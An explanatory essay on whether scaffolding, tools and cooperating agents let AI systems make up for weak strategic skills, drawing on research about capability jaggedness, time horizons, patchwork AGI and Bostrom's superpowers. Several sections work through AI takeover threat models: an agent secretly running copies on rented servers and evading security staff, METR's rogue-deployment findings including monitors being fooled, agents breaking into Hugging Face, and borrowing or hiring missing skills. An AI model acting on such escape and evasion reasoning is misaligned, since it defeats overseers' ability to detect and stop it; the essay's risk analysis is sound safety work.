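# Whether scaffolding, tools and cooperating agents make up for strategic skills an AI model lacks

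## Strategic skills and the things built around a model

An AI model that writes working software and proves theorems may still be poor at planning months ahead, learning from last week's events or judging whether a person is telling the truth. But developers seldom use such a model on its own. They add software that stores its notes, runs programs for it and connects it to other models, and some of these additions do work that the model does badly.

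Safety researchers disagree about what this means for the danger a model poses. An AI system pursuing large aims against people's wishes would have to anticipate what people will do, win some of them over, gain money or computing power, and keep a plan going for months or years. If a single model must have all of these abilities, the weakest of them limits what it can do, and a laboratory that finds a serious weakness has some reason to worry less. If the missing abilities can come from outside the model, the weakness is much less reassuring, and the model's strongest abilities may be the better guide to the risk.

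### What counts as a strategic skill

A strategic skill is an ability that an agent needs to pursue large aims in the real world against resistance. The idea follows *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post proposes that people worried about AI watch for agents that are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, instead of watching for "artificial general intelligence", a milestone that covers every human ability, including irrelevant ones. According to the post, such action currently requires modelling and predicting individuals and groups; social skills such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. Leading executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills.

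In the post, whether an agent meets the definition depends on its circumstances as well as its skill. A commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with little money would hardly mean that humanity had lost, and the author agreed that an agent without the means to act does not meet the definition. A bank account is a resource that anyone can give an agent, but turning a small account into a large one takes skill. Another commenter pointed out that people will have AI helpers too, so the human standard will rise. The author accepted this but doubted that it would keep people ahead, since AI systems could use many of the same aids. Here the author already assumes that an agent can borrow abilities, and does so again in remarking that an agent can pay or persuade people to do what it cannot.

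The list should also include learning from experience and noticing one's own errors, although the post does not name them separately. A year-long plan depends on guesses about customers, rivals and prices, and some will be wrong. People who resist a tactic also change their behaviour once they have seen it, so an agent that cannot learn will keep using the tactic after it stops working.

One reason noticing errors matters is that small risks add up over many decisions. If a year's work contains 100 important decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of getting through the year without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the chance of ending the year with no unrepaired mistake is about 90%, even if its first attempts are no better.

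### Measuring an uneven profile

Many researchers use the term jaggedness for an uneven capability profile, with marked strengths in some skills and marked weaknesses in others. It can show up even within one line of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents inside the company. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a model after training.

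Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on such profiles. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, start from a list of tasks. The list can follow human cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work that people actually give to deployed models. For each task they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

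z = (x − μ) / σ

They then cap z, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A J of zero means that the model stands equally far above or below people at everything, so a uniformly hopeless model would count as perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues work through two tasks for two versions of Google's Gemini:

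| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Average z | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is stronger and its abilities are more even, mainly because its visual reasoning caught up. The figures only illustrate the method. Their baselines also differ, because the mathematics scores, unlike the puzzle scores, come from an expert group.

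A more serious limitation for questions about strategy is that the index measures how uneven a model's abilities are, but not which ones are strong or weak. A model that is superb at persuasion and bad at arithmetic can get the same J as one with those abilities reversed. Because of the cap, J also doesn't show how far a model surpasses people. Assessing danger therefore requires the model's whole profile across tasks, including tasks that test strategic skills.

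Morris and colleagues think uneven abilities can make an AI system either more or less safe. A system with superhuman ability in one field and little common sense could cause accidents or be misused. But a very uneven system may also lack the breadth to carry out complex plans alone and so stay dependent on people to make up for its weaknesses, which arguably lowers the risk of losing control of it. That benefit depends on people being the ones who make up for the weaknesses. The formulas compare an unaided model with unaided people. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and suggest also measuring whole systems, including their tools.

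### One agent, step by step

A language model on its own produces text. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into its input, which has a maximum length. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It supplies the model's prompts, runs its action loop, handles its memory and calls tools or other models. A tool is any outside program or service that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

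Take an agent whose job is to run a small online stationery shop for a year. The owner gives it $5,000 and wants to have more than that at the end. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the input: the owner's instructions, a list of available tools and the latest events.
2. The model writes a proposed action, such as a request to open the shop's inbox.
3. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission and runs the email program.
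4. The scaffold adds the result, say a complaint about a late parcel, to the input and calls the model again.

The model can now propose a refund. The payment service then pays it, and the confirmation becomes part of the model's next input. The shop is a single-agent system because one model instance makes all the decisions in one loop, no matter how many tools it calls.

By March, the record of emails and orders is too long to fit in the model's input. The scaffold drops the oldest entries, including the one showing that the paper supplier took five weeks to deliver in January. So the owner adds a notes file where the model can write "paper supplier: allow five weeks", and the scaffold loads the file at the start of each session. The file is external memory, meaning records that are stored outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and put back into the input when needed,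 without changing the weights.

Devarajan and colleagues give an example of what happens without such records. Their agent used 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens, or word fragments, to fit a tracing program to a genetics application. It saved no reusable account of how it had done the job, so a second run would have to find everything out again. The researchers propose keeping a store of tested procedures. With this store and repeated attempts allowed, two cheaper models went from solving under 30% of a set of software tasks to about 90%.

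Notes do not make the agent look ahead. In the bare loop, it tends to deal with whatever arrived last, so the owner adds a planning step. Every Monday, the scaffold prompts the model for a plan for the coming months and keeps it in the input for the rest of the week. In June, the plan might include ordering next year's calendars by August. The scaffold ensures that the model plans regularly, but the same model writes the plan, so the plan is only as good as the model's sense of what customers will want in December.

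The model can use an outside solver, a program that finds the best answer to a precisely stated problem, to decide how many calendars to order. The shop buys a calendar for $4, sells it for $12 and cannot sell leftovers in January. Ordering one too few loses $8 of profit and ordering one too many loses $4, so the best order has an 8/(8 + 4), or two-in-three, chance of covering demand. The model estimates that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 300 to 900, and the solver returns 700, which is the exact answer for that estimate. But if a school that bought half of last year's calendars has found a cheaper supplier, the solver will still return 700 unless the model notices that the school has not been in touch and revises its estimate.

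A second agent might help here. The owner sets up another model instance, with its own instructions and input, to review every purchase above $500. The shop now has a multi-agent system, in which several model instances divide work, exchange messages or check one another. The reviewer asks which large customers have confirmed their orders, and the first agent finds that the school has not. A reviewer running on the same model reviews the case separately but adds no new knowledge, while a different model might have other strengths. Either way, the review helps only if the reviewer thinks of the right question and the first agent acts on the answer.

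### How fast the gaps are moving

A weakness in today's models may be gone from the next ones. The best-known measure of how fast models are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 50% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and relates each agent's success to the logarithm of the human time. An agent with a five-hour horizon may need far less than five hours to do a task that takes a person that long.

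*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

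The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide partly because the test contained few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

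Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

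METR's trend can't simply be extended to a year of work in the stationery shop, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks. Most jobs in the shop take minutes, and the hard part is judging people and using in the autumn what was learned in the spring. If the trend did apply, models would reach a year of full-time work, roughly 2,000 hours, in less than two years, since that is a little over six doublings from 27 hours at 3.6 months each.

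The November evidence is less impressive on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models that lead its capabilities index.

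In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, which may explain some of the gap. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the doubling time for software tasks is a poor guide to how soon a weakness in planning or judgment will disappear.

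## The case that a missing skill limits the whole system

If coding keeps improving faster than judgment, models may for a time be excellent programmers but poor strategists. On one view, such a model could do little against people trying to stop it, however good its code. The argument is that succeeding against resistance takes several skills at once, that failing at one of them usually ruins the whole attempt, and that scaffolding, tools and cooperating agents only imitate a missing skill.

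### How one weakness could be enough

Suppose an AI agent inside a company sets out to secretly keep copies of itself running on rented servers for a year. It needs software that installs and restarts the copies, money for the rent, and a believable story if the server provider asks who the customer is. It also has to predict what the company's security staff will check. The agent can't handle these jobs separately. For example, the easiest way to pay may also be the easiest to trace, so the agent has to judge who will look at the accounts when it chooses a payment method.

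An agent's worst skill may matter more than its average when people resist its plan, because they search for weak spots. Security staff don't need to be better programmers than the agent, since they can look wherever it is careless. A mathematician working on a proof faces no such search and can succeed without social skills.

The plan is a weakest-link combination, in which the poorest skill limits the result. If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each of the software, the money and the story right, and a 10% chance of avoiding the security staff, the plan works about 8.6% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. Making the agent perfect at the first three jobs would raise this only to 10%, whereas improving only its chance of avoiding the security staff, from 10% to 50%, would raise it to 43%.

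But the second premise depends on a failed attempt making later ones harder. With ten independent attempts, the same agent has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The premise is most plausible where the first failure alerts people, who then cut off the agent's access or watch it more closely, and much weaker where failed attempts go unnoticed.

As for the third premise, the agent has to operate whatever aid it gets, and operating it well may take some of the missing skill. Suppose the agent keeps a file on everything the security staff do, and the file records that they checked the billing records in March. The agent still has to infer whether an odd invoice worried them enough to start checking every month, and an agent that could infer this would already be fairly good at predicting people.

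### An engine with a defective part

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure how close a model comes, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that draws on more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth ten points. They scored two OpenAI models:

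| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage come from tests in which a model learns something in one session and has to use it in another. In one test, the model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it has to reproduce a phone number, apply a cipher by name or keep to a user's preferences about punctuation. The rules require testers to switch off external tools, so the zeros don't show how the model would have done with a notes file.

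Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of a high-performance engine, which the weakest components limit no matter how well the others work. But their total score adds up points, so a strong ability can offset a weak one. They acknowledge that a model with 90 points and none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that its total would hide, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. The scores also can't confirm the engine comparison, because although GPT-5 stored nothing lasting, they don't measure how much worse this made it at a long project.

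Developers work around such gaps by using a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is the context window, the amount of input a model can take in at once. Developers fill it with entire codebases or long histories, using working memory in place of long-term storage. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

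Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model then makes up fewer facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept looking things up in a database as a substitute for a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. Since that module is also an added part, they can't be objecting to all such additions.

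The objection that a workaround is not the real ability matters more to people measuring what a model can do by itself than to people dealing with the whole system. A negotiator who reads excellent notes about last month's meeting may bargain as well as one who remembers it. The objection that workarounds fail as tasks get longer is more relevant to danger, but there is already some evidence against it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents can now complete versions that would take people weeks.

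This evidence has limits, however. A half-finished program is a good record of the work so far, and an agent can easily check whether each part behaves like the original. A year of dealing with suspicious people leaves a much messier record, and the agent may find out that it misjudged someone only when it is too late to recover.

### Falling short of AGI is not the same as being safe

A system without long-term memory storage fails to be AGI almost by definition, because AGI requires 100 points and such a system can get at most 90. Whether it could pursue large aims against people's wishes is a separate question, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it couldn't. They note that some kinds of "strategically relevant AI" can arrive before AGI. Their list of such kinds includes AI that can engineer pandemic pathogens, AI that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns against power grids or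 financial systems, and AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

The AGI score also counts many skills that a strategist doesn't need. GPT-5 got no points for keeping a beat or judging music, for example. Planning is worth one point and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is worth two, and GPT-5 got all three. A sample planning question asks for a 14-day trip through three European cities with a fixed window for meeting a friend. A theory-of-mind question asks whether a shopper carrying a can of crisps to the cashier is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. A model could answer both correctly and still be poor at predicting what an investigator will do next.

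A low score on one ability, or even a zero, is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. Long-term memory probably matters for an AI that has to defend itself for years against people who keep changing their methods, but it matters much less for a cyberattack that is over in a weekend.

### Building strong agents from weak ones

Another way to fill a gap is to combine many agents. In 2018, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether this can work when no single agent understands the task. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* sets out his objections to Christiano's method and includes Christiano's replies.

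Christiano wanted a way to build powerful AI that remains aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want. His plan was to start with weak agents that had no harmful aims, combine them into a more capable group, train a new agent to imitate the group, and repeat. In the version Yudkowsky had heard, each agent imitates a person working for one day, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month.

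Yudkowsky considered copies of an agent that each start out knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra by evening, and then stop for good. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without computing all of them. The agents can send each other messages and even write textbooks, but a newcomer has only a day to read them. He chose this technique because he knew of no everyday way to explain it. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought that someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus could not understand Hessian-free optimization well enough to use it in a design.

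He did see one way for the group to succeed. The agents could follow a vast program without knowing what it was for, much as a trained dog might operate a computer. But the understanding would then be in the program, which would have to come from somewhere.

In a second example, Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing neural network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains another network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, feeds the result back in, and repeats. If running the original for longer eventually stops helping, the procedure stops helping too, because nothing outside it can tell a better move from a worse one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo didn't have this problem. It searched through possible continuations, and the rules of Go determine who has won, so it had a verifier, something that can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

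Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He thought the real disagreement was over how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he proposed to settle it by testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He would not use the Hessian-free example, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought that some feasible tasks might be even harder to break up.

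Unlike the agents in the example, today's models have learned calculus in training, but they face the same problem when a task requires understanding that takes longer to build up than any one instance lasts. A new model instance that takes over a year-long campaign can read its predecessors' notes, but it may need something like their experience to use those notes well.

The exchange does not support the idea that weak components make AI safe. Yudkowsky was criticising an alignment method that he thought would probably fail with weak agents and would "just plain kill you" with superintelligent ones. He also warned that a group of harmless agents could form a system cleverer than any of them, which might learn to manipulate its own members into approving of it.

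### METR's judgement in May 2026

The idea that a missing skill limits the whole system is also used in assessing real systems. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. The report examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission, like the copies on the rented servers.

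METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

This conclusion rested broadly on the agents' weaknesses in strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR drew on six benchmarks, information from the companies, public evidence and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The same agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check.

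This is better evidence about danger than a test of an unaided model, because the agents already had scaffolds and tools. Anyone who thinks aids can make up for the missing skills has to point to better aids than those. The agents' weaknesses limited how large a rogue deployment could get and how long it could last, but not whether one could begin, so a missing skill can be the main limit on one aim and hardly matter for another.

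The report also gives some support to the premise that aids are a poor substitute for a missing skill, at least when that skill is stealth. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR found that the most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. If an agent has to write down a secret plan to follow it, investigators can read the plan, so an aid to planning can make hiding harder.

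Even so, a company can rely on this only while it reads what its agents write. The monitors METR looked at caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied.

METR did not expect its May judgement to hold for long, and warned that rapid progress would make more robust rogue deployments substantially more plausible within months. The assessment covered February and March 2026, before OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, time horizons have doubled more than twice since March, so the May judgement is a poor guide to what agents can do in December.

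The November results suggest that judgment still lags behind coding, and Newsroom America reports a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This lag may protect people less than it seems to. Good strategic judgment is slow to confirm, but whether an agent got past a monitor is usually clear at once, so stealth could improve faster.

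### When the parts lack a skill that the whole has

The most general reply to the argument is that a system can have a skill that one of its components lacks. Yudkowsky himself makes this point using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so well that people outside receive sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that a system can do this without understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. He uses this against Christiano, arguing that if a whole can have an understanding that its parts lack, it can also have bad aims that they lack.

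Which of them is right about understanding hardly matters for questions about danger. The people outside get good answers either way, and an agent could act on equally good predictions of what a security team would do. Yudkowsky also remarks that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but could not imitate one without pencil and paper. Writing the steps down lets the person do long division that would be hopeless in the head, although the paper contains no knowledge of arithmetic.

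In both examples, someone has already worked out the rules to follow. Schools teach the steps of long division, and Searle assumes a rulebook for Chinese. Nobody has a comparable rulebook for outwitting an investigator, so the examples don't show that every skill can come from elsewhere. But they disprove the third premise as a general rule, because in each one a system has a skill that one of its parts lacks. A company that relies on a particular weakness therefore still needs evidence that its agents' tools, notes and collaborators can't make up for it.

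## The case that a missing skill can be supplied from outside

On a second view, a weak skill in the model offers little reassurance, because security staff who try to stop an AI agent have to deal with whatever it does, no matter which component made that possible. The agent acts as a whole system, which has every skill it can call, hire or copy. An agent trying to keep copies of itself on rented servers can call a program that compares server prices, hire a freelancer to talk to the provider's billing department, and copy a freely downloadable model that is better at judging people.

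If this is right, whichever component is best at a step in the agent's plan does that step. Working alone, the agent had only a 10% chance of avoiding the security staff, which limited the whole plan's chance of success to about 8.6%. An outside component that could avoid them 60% of the time would raise the plan's chance to about 51%. Even if half of all handovers failed completely, the plan would still work about 26% of the time, three times as often as when the agent works alone. These estimates assume that such a component exists and that the agent could recognise it.

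People are the main precedent for supplying missing skills from outside. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, points out that human abilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years without a matching change in intelligence. People gained farming, transport and computers by building up shared knowledge and dividing it among specialists. But they already had ordinary human judgment when they used each new tool, so the precedent is weaker for an agent that lacks it.

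### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) develop this view most fully, calling it the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define AGI as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. They think the first such system may be a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. Each task would go to the agent with the most skill or the best tools for it. If no agent were good enough, the agents would split the task, restate it or work on it together.

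Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents writing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to look for trends, and agent A writes the summary. They say the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

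However, the agents in this example differ mostly in their tools. One capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could probably write the same report in a single loop. Each step also produces something easy to pass on, such as a table of revenues. Asking the group whether the company's chief executive is bluffing about a merger would be a harder test, because none of the four agents is especially good at reading people.

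Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the best general models are too expensive for most tasks, which leaves room for cheaper specialists. They also think AI agents can coordinate better than people, because agents exchange messages very quickly, one coordinator can deal with all of them directly, and copies of the same model are less likely to work against each other. But copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a network meant to supply missing skills needs agents that differ, and those may be harder to coordinate.

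Agents also have to find one another and exchange requests in a shared format. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol serve this purpose. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents' own skills.

Whether companies use specialist agents depends on transaction costs, the money and effort it takes to put an agent to work. If a specialist agent would save a company $2 on a task but costs $5 to connect to, the company won't use it. If a common standard cuts that cost to ten cents, thousands of companies may start using specialists at about the same time. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such a rush could outpace work on safety. While costs stay high, the network of agents stays sparse and general ability emerges more slowly.

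A better orchestrator could also improve a network suddenly. In a project with ten handovers, each of which must go to a suitable agent, an orchestrator that chooses well 70% of the time gets all ten right about 3% of the time. One that chooses well 95% of the time gets all ten right about 60% of the time, even though the other agents have learned nothing new.

This could make the orchestrator the weakest part of the system, because delegation is itself a strategic skill. The orchestrator has to decide which agent should do what and notice when the wrong one has the job. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might manage without a central orchestrator if agents can look up one another's skills and buy the ones they lack, though every agent that buys would then have to choose well.

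The paper argues for the hypothesis but contains no experiment of its own. It draws analogies with companies and markets, reasons from the economics of specialisation, and cites other researchers' work on uneven skills and multi-agent systems. It also relies on a dated premise, that most models' time horizons on software tasks are below three hours. The best public models now far exceed that. As single models improve, a network has fewer gaps to fill, though specialists may still be cheaper.

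*Superminds Test* (2026) looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, an online forum for AI agents, and found that it did not emerge spontaneously. As a group, the agents did no better at complex reasoning than individual leading models, and they rarely combined information held by different agents. Most posts got no reply. This is evidence against the idea that general ability appears wherever enough agents meet, but it is much weaker evidence about teams with an orchestrator and an assigned task.

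*From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and suggests that automated companies of many AGI agents could be superintelligent as a group. But those agents would already be general, so the suggestion gives little support to the claim that agents can fill one another's gaps.

Tomašev and colleagues see safety benefits as well as risks in a patchwork of agents. They think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and restrict transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. They propose closed or partly closed markets in which agents have permanent identities, leave deposits that they lose if they misbehave, and stop automatically when activity looks dangerous. An agent that openly borrows skills in such a market would leave a record of doing so.

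### General ability spread over many services

The patchwork hypothesis builds on Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler instead described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing aircraft parts. Together, these systems could do anything people expect of an AGI, including long-term planning.

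Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers the region containing the tasks it can do. To match a task to a service, a neural network would turn the task's description into a list of numbers giving its position, and a search program would find the nearest services. Drexler noted that the online retailer Alibaba already matched customers to products this way, on a scale of billions.

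If no existing service can do a task, a service that develops other services builds one that can. The first user has to wait and pay for data and computing power, but the new service is then available to later users. On this view, a missing skill only causes a delay, provided that the developing service knows how to build what is missing.

Drexler's evidence for dividing up work came from human organisations and from machine learning. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, and he argued that coordinating them takes knowledge that overlaps only a little with their own. He also described a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small networks. These networks became specialists during training, although nobody had assigned them roles. But they learned those roles together in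 one system, whereas an agent looking for help usually has to use components that other people built for other purposes.

Drexler offered this largely as a case for safety. If services can do everything useful, nobody needs to build a risky general agent. He also expected people to keep making strategic decisions. They may have to let AI control a missile defence system because it must react quickly, but strategic decisions leave time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options to a person.

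If a head of government can get a good strategy by asking such a service for one, so can an AI agent that is poor at strategy, unless someone controls who may ask. Drexler accepted that services could help people with bad intentions and make it easier to build dangerous agents. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. Drexler's main answer was that defenders could have highly capable services before dangerous agents arrive and use them to prepare.

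*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) is one of two later papers that defend the idea that specialists can add up to general intelligence. It argues that human intelligence is itself mostly narrow and brittle expertise, so an "archipelago" of specialised experts would count as generally intelligent too. If so, the complaint by Hendrycks and colleagues that workarounds create an illusion of generality is weaker. But whether the system counts as generally intelligent matters little to an investigator, who would want to know whether any of its experts is good at deceiving investigators.

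*Position* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for preferring specialised agents to one ever-larger model. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no system can do best at every conceivable task. The theorem alone doesn't favour teams, because it also applies to the system made up of a team and the program that assigns its tasks. The argument therefore depends on the paper's claim that real-world tasks break up into parts that suit different agents. This is plausible for much of engineering, but whether strategic tasks break up this way is in dispute.

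### Using one strong skill to get the others

Bostrom considered a different possibility in *Superintelligence*, where an AI makes the skill it lacks. He listed six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8* summarises along with their uses:

| Superpower | What it could give an AI that wants control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improvements to its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Ways to reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
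| Social manipulation | Human support and escape from human control |
| Hacking | Stolen hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on gaining control |

An AI with the first superpower, skill at AI research, could use it to get the other five. If it is bad with people, it can design a version of itself that is good with them. Bostrom expected an early self-improving AI to be strong in programming and mathematics and perhaps weak socially, but he warned against assuming that it would stay that way. An AI that is good at strategy could improve more slowly by arranging for human researchers to work on it.

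This argument's starting point looks more realistic than it did in 2014, because AI agents now do part of the research at leading companies. The difficult step is getting from research skill to strategic skill. An AI developing other models would, like human developers, lack a quick way to tell good strategic judgments from bad ones. Unless it found one, it could make many new models, but none would be a better strategist. It would also need a lot of computing power, which is hard to use in secret, though it would not need secrecy if its company had asked it to improve the next model.

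Bostrom thought an AI with only one of the superpowers might never exist, because building a machine with any one of them would probably require solving the whole problem of AI. An engineering AI, for example, might need broad abilities to interpret requests and deal with unexpected faults. He also thought a large collective of human-like minds could conceivably be enormously productive and still lack the strategizing superpower.

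Bostrom doubted that numbers can always replace quality, because some problems have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately. He suggested that some kinds of strategy are like this, and compared them to writing a great novel, which an office full of hack writers could not do. His argument therefore supports self-improvement much more than recruiting mediocre helpers as a way for an AI to make up for a missing skill.

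His superpowers are also relative, since an AI has one only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler distinguished these from supercapabilities, which are enormous by present standards but which others may have too. The difference matters for borrowed skills because the security team can usually call the same service as the agent, so an agent that borrows good strategic advice may gain no advantage in strategy. It may not need one, though, if it is a much better programmer than the people trying to stop it and only poor strategy held it back.

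### Paying or persuading people

People can also supply a skill that an AI lacks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes but can pay or persuade people to solve them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* applies the same idea to intelligence. An AI that is superb at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it, and so could one with an ordinary person's social skill and plenty of money, perhaps from business or hacking.

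Tomašev and colleagues also allow a patchwork AGI to include people. They acknowledge that almost any AI could count as general with enough human help, so they limit people to narrow, specialised or physical tasks and require that the AI agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work. Such a network would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

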